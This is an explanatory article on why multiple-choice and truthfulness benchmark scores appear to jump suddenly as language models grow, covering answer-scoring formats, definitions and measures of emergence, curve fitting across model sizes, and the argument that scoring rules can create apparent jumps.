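# Sudden jumps in multiple-choice and truthfulness scores as instruction-tuned language models grow

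## How multiple-choice and truthfulness tests score a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers often build models of the same design in several sizes, and researchers compare them by giving them all the same test. Multiple-choice tests are popular because a computer can mark them. On most of these tests, scores rise as the models get larger. On some, the small and medium-sized models all score about as well as random guessing, and then one size scores far higher. Researchers disagree about what such a jump means.

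DeepMind's Gopher models are a well-known example of a sudden jump. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In the developers' own report, *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) measured 25.7% at 417 million parameters, 27.3% at 1.4 billion, 29.5% at 7.1 billion and 60.0% at 280 billion.

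The flat stretch runs a little past 6 billion parameters. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion, so the rise could have come at any point in that fortyfold gap, or gradually across all of it. The gap does not explain the whole effect, because the score also rose faster relative to size, by about 3 points per tenfold increase between 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters and about 19 after that. The jump did not occur in every subject. From the 7.1-billion model to the largest, high-school psychology rose from 31.4% to 81.8%, while high-school mathematics went from 23.0% to 23.7% and abstract algebra fell from 28.0% to 25.0%.

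### Scale, loss and tuning

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets. Training tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model processes while it learns. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the compute *C* is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

an approximation that *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out the correction. The rule holds up well against published figures: *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 400 million parameters and 7.7 billion tokens, and the formula gives 1.85 × 10¹⁹. The result does depend on which parameters one counts. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal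 Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for instance, normally counts only those in the model's linear layers.

"Scale" can mean parameters, training tokens or compute, so it matters which one a graph shows. DeepMind trained every Gopher model on 300 billion tokens, so parameters and compute rise together in that family, from 7.1 billion parameters and about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to 280 billion parameters and about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. If a researcher tests one model at successive points in its training, tokens and compute increase while the number of parameters stays fixed.

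Training reduces the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, the loss on it is 0.69; if it gave 1/100, the loss is 4.6. Across a whole body of text, loss falls with scale along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Ganguli and colleagues argued that a sudden gain on one task is compatible with this, because any single task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. They compared it to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average. Their argument shows why a jump is possible, but not why MMLU scores in particular jumped when they did.

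A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with another question, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions or conversations paired with suitable replies, often with a later stage that rewards the replies people prefer. Early examples were FLAN and T0. Rae and colleagues noted that this tuning improved results even on tasks outside the tuning data. Gopher's 60% comes from a base model. To get base models to answer, testers put a few solved questions before the real one (five in this case), which is called few-shot prompting.

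### The tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They assembled it from practice questions that students found free online, including material for the US medical licensing examination. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and the test set now in use has 14,042 questions with four options each. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then 43.9% at 175 billion, a pattern much like Gopher's.

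ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is easier for people because its questions come from school science tests for children of about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 of these questions and ran two simple programs on them. One searched a large body of text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other picked the option whose words most often appear near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, of which 1,172 are for testing. One Challenge Set question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it (its luster).

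The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most likely of four endings to a short passage from a video caption or a how-to article. A language model wrote the wrong endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, then trained classifiers to spot the fakes, replaced the ones that were easy to spot, and repeated the process. People still chose correctly 95.6% of the time, while the best model of that year scored 47.3%.

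*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. In its main form the model writes an answer, and there is also a multiple-choice form. A model can fail because it has learned human errors too well, so a larger model will not necessarily do better.

The multiple-choice sets are no longer hard for strong models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* described models reaching baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC by 2024. The sets are still used for smaller models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which tests models on MMLU and ARC.

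The chance level is the average score from random guessing. For a question with *k* options it is 1/*k*, and for a test it is the average of 1/*k* over the questions. This is 25% for MMLU and HellaSwag, and very nearly 25% for ARC, where a few questions have three or five options. A model can score at chance without answering randomly. If the correct letters are evenly spread, a model that always answers "A" will also score near 25%, whatever it knows about the subject.

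### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so the tester has to decide how to turn these into a choice of answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice tests, illustrates this decision with a school question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The options are (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz, and the correct answer is iron.

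In the letter format, the prompt lists the options with their labels and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them. The marking program ignores nearly all of these and takes the largest of four:

choice = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(ℓ | question and listed options).

Suppose B is the correct answer, and the model gives B a probability of 3%, each other letter 1%, and the word "The" 40%. The model still gets the point, because the scoring compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 on MMLU this way.

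The cloze format leaves the list out. The program places "iron" after "Answer:", records how probable the model finds it there, does the same for the other three materials, and picks the most probable. When an answer *a* runs to several tokens, the program adds up their log-probabilities,

s(a) = Σ ln p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

usually with a correction for length. Continuing a text is exactly what a base model has practised, and GPT-3's developers adopted the method because it drew much better results from their model. But it breaks down on options like "none of the above", and a model facing a "which of the following" question never sees what follows.

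When a test scores generated answers, the model writes a reply token by token, as it would for a chatbot user, and a program searches the reply for a choice. The program can easily read "B", but "The core is mostly iron" names no letter, so whether this correct answer gets credit depends on how strict the program is. For this reason, the EngGPT2 comparison used both a strict and a flexible program on ARC, since models that reason before answering write long replies. A reply that the program cannot read earns no credit, so a model can score below chance.

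The imaginary model that gives 3% to B and 40% to "The" is right if a program compares its letter probabilities and wrong if the program reads the first token it writes. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives another example, in which a model ranks the correct letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote". The company, which hosts openly released models, investigated because its public ranking in 2023 showed much lower MMLU scores for the LLaMA models than their developers had published. Its staff ran the same models through three marking programs, all nominally MMLU.

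| Model | Letter probabilities (%) | Generated letter (%) | Full-answer probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

The last column is a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options, as in the letter format, but the program scores each label together with its text ("B. iron").

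By letter probabilities, the smaller Falcon model is at chance and the larger one is 30 points higher, the same pattern as in the Gopher result. By full-answer probabilities on the same questions, the smaller model is already 10 points above chance and the larger one leads it by less than 18. LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower by full-answer probabilities than by letter probabilities, so the choice of method can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's.

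The better format depends on the test. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models without solved examples in the prompt. The models averaged 63.6% in the letter format and 40.1% in the cloze format on MMLU, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose a format for each question, which beat each model's better single format on HellaSwag by 5.7 points on average. The classifier's input included the position of the correct answer, so the gain doesn't indicate what score is attainable, but it does show that models get some questions right in their worse format and wrong in their better one.

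### What a jump can mean

Gopher's other results hint that the answer format matters. On RACE-h, a high-school reading test, Rae and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The three models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, and then the largest model jumped to 71.6%. On HellaSwag, where they compared the probabilities of the endings themselves, the smaller models were already fairly strong and accuracy climbed with size. But the two tests also ask for different things, so this comparison cannot show whether the format or the content made the difference.

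One explanation is that the larger model knows facts that the smaller ones don't, or can do reasoning that they can't. Gopher's results by subject fit this explanation, because the gains were large in subjects that depend on knowledge and absent in abstract algebra. The results are weaker evidence of the size at which models gain this knowledge, because smaller models might have had much of it but been unable to show it.

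That possibility is the compliance explanation, in which the larger model has learned to answer in the required form, by connecting its choice to a letter or by following the instruction to reply with one. Gu and colleagues found evidence of hidden knowledge when they gave ARC-Challenge to 15 base models. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze. An early result from Hendrycks and colleagues is weaker evidence for the same explanation. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on other question-answering sets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, against 26.0% for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. This evidence is weaker because the extra training could have taught UnifiedQA content as well as form, and because its marking program matched the text of its replies to the options.

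Under the measurement explanation, the jump comes from how answers are scored. Suppose the probability of the correct letter rises steadily from 10% to 25% as models in a family grow, while a wrong letter stays at 26%. Accuracy on that question is zero for all of these models, but a slightly larger model that puts the correct letter above 26% gets full credit. A small question set can also produce a large difference by chance, and testing only a few model sizes can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

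These explanations can all be true of the same jump, and they can amplify one another. Say a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, names the right letter for a share *b* of those, and guesses among four options otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = ¼ + ¾ · k · b.

A small model with *k* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 scores 27%. Doubling its knowledge, *k*, to 0.6 raises the score only to 29.5%, which would look like no progress on a graph. Raising *b* to 0.9 while keeping *k* at 0.3 gives 45%. Making both changes gives 65.5%, a gain of 38 points. Made separately, the two changes would add a total of about 20 points, and the other 18 or so appear only when both are made together.

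## What counts as a threshold

Many researchers call an ability that appears with such a jump "emergent". The usual definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near chance up to some critical scale, then rise well above chance. They added that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

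Wei and colleagues list both MMLU and TruthfulQA as emergent abilities, with MMLU emerging at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 and TruthfulQA at 280 billion in Gopher. They don't specify how close to chance the smaller models must score. They describe models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer as no better than guessing on MMLU, but the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher scored 29.5%, when guessing would score 25%. On 14,042 questions, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

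### Sharpness and unpredictability

The definition requires a rise in score to be both sharp and unpredictable. A rise is sharp if the score goes from chance to well above it within a narrow range of scale. It is unpredictable if the scale at which it will occur cannot be predicted from the results of smaller models. The two properties are easy to confuse because scores that stay flat before a rise give forecasters no trend to extrapolate.

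Such a forecast failed for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign GPT-3's developers had suggested, after improving markedly between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

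A sharp rise can still be predictable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) forecasts emergence on four tasks, including MMLU. The method is to fine-tune models that are too weak for a task on varying amounts of data for it, then extrapolate to very little data. Each forecast was a level of loss, and all four fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. (Nats are the units of the loss defined earlier, and a difference of 0.1 changes the typical probability of the next token by about 10%.) However, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the supposedly weak models had already passed the emergence point, and this could be seen only from the results of larger models.

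In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) found another way to predict a jump, by grouping questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose and then fell. The average barely moved until scores on the easy questions began to improve again, and then it rose sharply. Wu and Lo built a forecasting method that extends the trends in the two groups, which the average hides.

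Scores can also be unpredictable without jumping suddenly. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, fitted smooth curves to the scores of 1,186 models. Above roughly 7 billion parameters, the curves for ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU fluctuate without sudden jumps, so the trend among smaller models is a poor guide to the scores of larger ones.

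### Putting a number on a jump

The simplest measure comes from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. For models in order of size whose scores rise overall, it is

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / (median gap between neighbouring models).

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gaps between successive scores are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median gap is 10. The range is 85 points, which is 8.5 times the median gap.

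There is no agreed cutoff for the emergence score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that many jumps are products of the scoring rule, counted a result as emergent only if its score was above 100. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and would also accept scores between 20 and 100. On the MMLU results given earlier, two of the best-known examples of emergence fall below even the looser cutoff, with emergence scores of 34.3 / 2.2 = 15.6 for Gopher and 19.0 / 1.1 = 17.3 for GPT-3.

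That result reflects the measure more than the models. If scores rise in equal steps, the emergence score equals the number of steps, which is 3 for four models and 9 for ten. A score of 8.5 therefore suggests a jump among four models but is not unusual among ten. A tiny median gap can also inflate the score. Five models scoring 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1 and 35.0 get an emergence score of 100, although the largest gained only 10 points. And because the formula uses the models' order but not their sizes, it treats Gopher's fortyfold gap in size like any other step.

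A fitted curve does take the distances into account. The hinge is flat at chance up to an emergence point and then rises in a straight line:

score(x) = c for x ≤ e, and c + m(x − e) for x > e.

*x* is the base-10 logarithm of scale, *c* is the chance level, *e* is the emergence point and *m* is the gain per tenfold increase in scale. The hinge changes slope at *e* but does not jump, so a model just past the emergence point scores barely above chance. It also has no ceiling, so it is unsuitable for models that get nearly everything right.

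The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with both a floor and a ceiling:

score(x) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βx)).

In this formula, e is Euler's number, *y₀* is the floor, *L* is the height of the rise, *a* sets its position and *β* sets its steepness. The middle 80% of the rise spans 4.4/*β* tenfold increases in scale, or about a thirteenfold increase when *β* = 4.

A sigmoid has no inherent emergence point, so researchers have to choose a rule for finding one. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which studies a copying mechanism that develops inside models as they train, fits three connected straight lines to the curve and takes the point where the first two meet. Earlier work used the steepest point, or the first point above a fixed threshold. These rules can give considerably different results. On a sigmoid that rises from 25% to 85% with β = 4,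 the score passes 30% at only a quarter of the scale at which the curve is steepest.

### Why a few sizes are not enough

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that most open model families come in only three to five sizes. They warn that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep sigmoid can look like a break. In a hypothetical example, an ability that follows a sigmoid from 25% to 65% with β = 8, centred on 10^22.5 FLOPs, would look much like one that leaps from 25% to 65% at that point.

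| Training compute (FLOPs) | Steep sigmoid (%) | Sudden break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10²¹ | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10²² | 25.7 | 65.0 − 40.0 = 25.0 |
| 10²³ | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 65.0 | 65.0 |

At the sizes tested, the sigmoid and the break never differ by more than 0.7 points, which is less than the effect of a slightly different prompt. Two more models, at 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²² FLOPs, would separate them, because the sigmoid gives about 32% and 58% there, while the break gives 25% and 65%. Testing more sizes can narrow the range of scale in which the rise takes place, but it cannot prove that a break exists, since a steeper sigmoid will always fit.

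Gopher is an extreme case because it has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. A hinge that starts at 25% and runs through the two largest models puts the emergence point at about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 4 billion parameters, which is below the gap. If the smaller model's 29.5% instead counts as part of the flat stretch, the emergence point could be almost anywhere inside the gap. The "280 billion" in the list by Wei and colleagues is therefore an upper limit, the size of the first model that clearly beat chance. GPT-3's 175 billion is also an upper limit, since the next model down had 13 billion.

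Meta trained its four LLaMA models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, using between about 4 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, a range that matches the upper part of Gopher's gap almost exactly. Their MMLU scores by letter probabilities, given earlier, rise with size without a sudden jump. This makes a gradual rise in Gopher's scores more plausible but doesn't prove it, because Meta used different data and many more tokens per parameter.

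### The choice of horizontal axis

The same scores can appear to jump or to level off, depending on the horizontal axis. Gopher's gains on MMLU suddenly accelerate when measured per tenfold increase in parameters. On a linear axis, its progress slows throughout, with gains per billion parameters added of 1.6 points between the first two models, 0.39 between the next two and 0.11 after that. Researchers prefer the logarithmic axis because loss falls so regularly on it, and because developers usually multiply the size of their models instead of adding a fixed amount. Those are good reasons, but a jump on a logarithmic axis only shows that gains accelerated relative to each multiplication of scale.

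The threshold also depends on whether the axis shows parameters or compute. Wei and colleagues put the emergence of MMLU subjects at 280 billion parameters in Gopher and at 70 billion in DeepMind's later Chinchilla. Both models took about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, because DeepMind trained the smaller one on far more tokens. A "critical size" in parameters therefore holds only for a particular amount of training. Wei and colleagues did not regard the scale at which an ability appears as fixed, and they expected better data to lower it.

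Ruan and colleagues replaced both measures with one built from test scores. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight tests, among them MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. They then looked for a few weighted combinations of the tests that would reproduce most of the differences between models (a technique called principal component analysis). One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. These three numbers form a model's capability, *S*. Within a family *f*, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

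S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f,

and the score on some other task is a sigmoid of capability,

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(w·S + b)).

The values of θ_f and ν_f differ from family to family because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The values of *w* and *b* depend on the task and are the same for every family, so all the models can be put on one graph. To keep the axis readable, Ruan and colleagues converted capability into the compute that one of Meta's Llama-2 models would need to match it.

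Ruan and colleagues tested their curves on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on the graph, scores that had seemed to jump followed smooth sigmoids. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves only to models with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, and the curves still predicted the stronger models well. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. Forecasts based on training compute were much worse. They published their curves in May 2024, and four months later the curves still predicted the scores of 20 new models well, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

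This is good evidence against unpredictability, but weaker evidence against sharpness. If a dozen abilities all jumped at the same model size, the capability measure would jump too, and each ability plotted against it would still look smooth. Against this possibility, Ruan and colleagues found that capability closely followed compute within each model family (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight line). But with only three to five models per family, a straight line can fit this well even when the gains are fairly uneven. Using the method on MMLU or TruthfulQA would also be partly circular, since both tests help define the capability measure.

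### Graphs that combine model families

Combining model families fills the gaps between sizes, but it can also create jumps. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) compares 30 models and graphs the best accuracy reached by any model up to each size. On many tests, the line jumps near 12 billion parameters and again near 50 billion. HELM attributes these jumps to T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training to make it respond well to prompts, and Anthropic-LM v4-s3, a 52-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. Most of the other models had neither kind of training. Because the line shows the best result so far, one unusually well-trained model raises it at that model's size and at every larger size until another model does better.

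The answer format made the difference even bigger. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the HELM team compared the Anthropic model with OPT, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They scored 55.8% and 58.6% respectively in a cloze format that corrected for how likely each answer is on its own, and 69.6% and 30.9% in the letter format. A graph of these two models could therefore show a gap of almost 40 points or practically none, depending on the format.

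The training method can also shift a threshold for instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues reported that, in one model family, instruction tuning worsened the results of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved results only at about 10²³ FLOPs. They also noted that another team soon got smaller models of a different design, T5, to follow instructions. T0++ is a model of that kind.

One exceptional model matters less in a sample of thousands than in a sample of 30. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate the best score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of compute. Most of these models had further training after the base stage. For each test they fitted a sigmoid that 98% of models should fall below, leaving room for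 2% above it so that a few unusually high scores don't determine the curve. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for a model above it as for one the same distance below.

For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, about twice Gopher's compute, they estimated these attainable scores:

| Test | Content | Attainable score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | instructions whose fulfilment a program can check | 82.8 |
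| BBH | difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder MMLU with up to ten options | 56.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest group of competition mathematics problems | 53.9 |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps about a story | 53.5 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4 |

To check the curves, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On average, the share of new models below the sigmoid was 2.2 percentage points away from the intended 98%. The gap was 2.8 points for a staircase, which has a separate level for each range of compute, and 3.6 points for a flat line, which ignores compute. The staircase had fitted the original models slightly better than the sigmoid, so its steps seem to partly reflect noise.

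The curves for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR hardly moved over time, but the one for mathematics did. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A minimum size for hard mathematics estimated from the early results would have been badly wrong a few years later.

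Individual model families can improve suddenly even when the limit on the best scores rises smoothly. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, even as the limit rose steadily. A family could score at chance for three sizes and jump at the fourth without changing the curve, as long as other families had already reached those scores.

Sun and colleagues studied the typical model rather than the best one. Their 1,186 models came from Hugging Face's public ranking in January 2024 and ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters. For each of six tests, they fitted a flexible curve of score against parameter count, adjusting for each model's architecture. Parameter count had a clear effect on every test, and they concluded that no curve had the flat start that emergence requires. Their own description of MMLU fits this conclusion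 poorly, because they report no increase in score over the smallest fifth of the models, up to 1.3 billion parameters. TruthfulQA scores fell at first, then rose, and ended lower than they began.

Sun and Wang extended the analysis in 2025 with 4,569 models on six harder tests. According to Berti and colleagues, they found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. Scores rose gradually until models reached about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, then became erratic. Sun and Wang called the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

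These results show that no single size marks a jump for language models in general. They are much less informative about any one family, because averaging can erase jumps, just as a line of best results can create them. Suppose ten families each jump from 25% to 65%, but at ten different sizes. Their average rises in ten steps of 4 points, and a smooth curve drawn through it shows no jump. The 2024 analysis's adjustment for architecture does not prevent this, because it only moves the whole curve up or down for each architecture and so cannot represent two architectures that jump at different sizes.

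## Scoring rules that turn gradual change into a jump

Even with many sizes on the graph, a model family can appear to improve suddenly because of how the test awards points. If an almost correct answer earns nothing, a model can improve considerably before its score rises. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps arise this way, and that researchers can create or remove a jump by scoring the same outputs differently. But they also wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the published examples appeared to be mirages.

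### The argument from long answers

The argument begins with the steady fall in loss. As an illustration, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed that a model's loss per token follows a power law in its number of parameters, *N*:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0.

Loss is −ln *p*, so the probability of the correct token is *p* = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows.

The next step depends on the scoring rule. Exact match awards a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens and the model's errors on them are independent, then

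exact match ≈ p^L.

Errors are not really independent, since one forgotten carry in a sum can spoil several digits. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged this and used the formula as an approximation. For a five-token answer it gives:

| Probability of each token (*p*) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59 |

Each step removes one expected error, but exact match gains 14 points from the first step and 42 from the second. The paper's alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls by about one at each step.

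Substituting the power law into *p*^L gives a less obvious result:

p^L = e^(−L(N/c)^α) = e^(−(N/(cK))^α), where K = L^(1/|α|).

The accuracy curve for *L*-token answers is the one-token curve shifted to models *K* times as large. The same factor appears in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026). With α = −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to be as accurate on five-token answers as on one-token answers. On a logarithmic axis, the two curves have the same shape and the same maximum steepness, about 42 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters for α = −0.5 and 8 points for α = −0.1.

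Long answers can therefore keep small models' scores near zero and move the rise into a range where developers have trained few models. But the rise is steep only if loss on the task falls quickly with scale, which a smooth fall in loss on general text does not guarantee.

### Tests on arithmetic

Published arithmetic scores fit the formula fairly well. On three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy therefore rises by 21 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models, and by 64 between the last two. If the answers have three digits, each digit is one token and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, or 22%, 43% and 93%. It rises by 64 points per tenfold increase and then by 44, so the acceleration disappears. However, three scores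 cannot show whether the errors are independent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance.

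They then generated more questions, because a weak model can score zero on a small test even when its true accuracy is slightly above zero. On the larger test, every model scored above chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as *p*^L implies.

Berti and colleagues find the plots less convincing. Several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the paper describes its formula as matching the data "qualitatively" without measuring the fit. The plot with extra questions also has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as one from 0.1% to 1%. Accuracy on the longer answers still rises on that plot from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model.

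This criticism is right about sharpness. The extra questions weaken the claim of unpredictability, because forecasters can extrapolate from small models' scores if those scores are low but measurable. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth curve in that range is an assumption.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 needs one correction even though it is off by 7,000, while 9699 needs three corrections and is off by 25. Edit distance gives partial credit for correct digits. That is a reasonable way to test a claim about tokens, but it does not show how close a model came to doing the sum correctly.

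### The evidence from BIG-bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then examined which scoring rules had produced jumps on BIG-bench, whose contributors used 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four of those metrics. Two of the four, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade awards a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

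They ran the same check with the emergence score and found possible jumps under at most five metrics. Berti and colleagues consider the cutoff of 100 used there too strict, but that objection does not affect the 92%, which comes from the hand-made list. However, both metrics are very common in BIG-bench, so they would account for many of the jumps even if the scoring rule had no effect. The 92% therefore needs to be compared with the share of all results that used these metrics.

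Chance may also explain some of the jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warned that a few of these are likely to look emergent by chance.

To show that a metric could create a jump on its own, they tested image models, for which they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the count rose suddenly with network size for certain cutoffs. They saw a similar jump when a network had to classify several handwritten characters correctly to earn one point. These experiments show that a scoring rule can turn gradual improvement into a jump, but not that scoring rules caused the jumps reported in language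 models.

### Why multiple choice needs a different argument

On MMLU in the letter format, the answer is a single token, so *L* is 1, *p*^L equals *p*, and the argument from long answers does not apply. Multiple-choice grading is still harsh, because the model earns no credit on a question until it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option.

The margin measures how close the model is to that point:

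m = ln p(correct option) − ln p(strongest wrong option).

The model gets the question right when *m* is above zero. On a test of *n* questions,

accuracy = (number of questions with m > 0) / n.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which accuracy is the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. Here the score is the margin and the threshold is zero.

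Suppose each question's margin rises with model size and crosses zero once. Accuracy at any size is then the share of questions that have crossed zero by that size, including those the smallest models got right. The gain between two neighbouring sizes is the share that cross between them. Each MMLU question is worth only 0.007 points, so a sudden change on one question barely moves the average. For accuracy to rise by 30 points, about 4,200 more questions must flip from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

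The scoring rule therefore produces a jump only if many questions flip from wrong to right at similar model sizes. A preference for a particular answer letter can cause this, because it lowers the correct answer's score relative to that letter by the same amount on many questions.

In a hypothetical model family, every model favours the letter A by 1 nat on every question, which makes A about 2.7 times as probable as each other letter. A is correct on a quarter of the questions, so the models start at 25% accuracy. On each of the other questions, evidence for the correct letter starts to grow at some model size, by 1 nat for each tenfold increase in parameters. The model's answer switches from A to the correct letter when this evidence outweighs the preference for A, at ten times the size where the growth began.

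In the spread-out case, the gains begin at model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. In the bunched case, they all begin between 1 and 2 billion.

| Parameters | Accuracy, spread out (%) | Accuracy, bunched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 25 |
| 10 billion | 50 | 25 |
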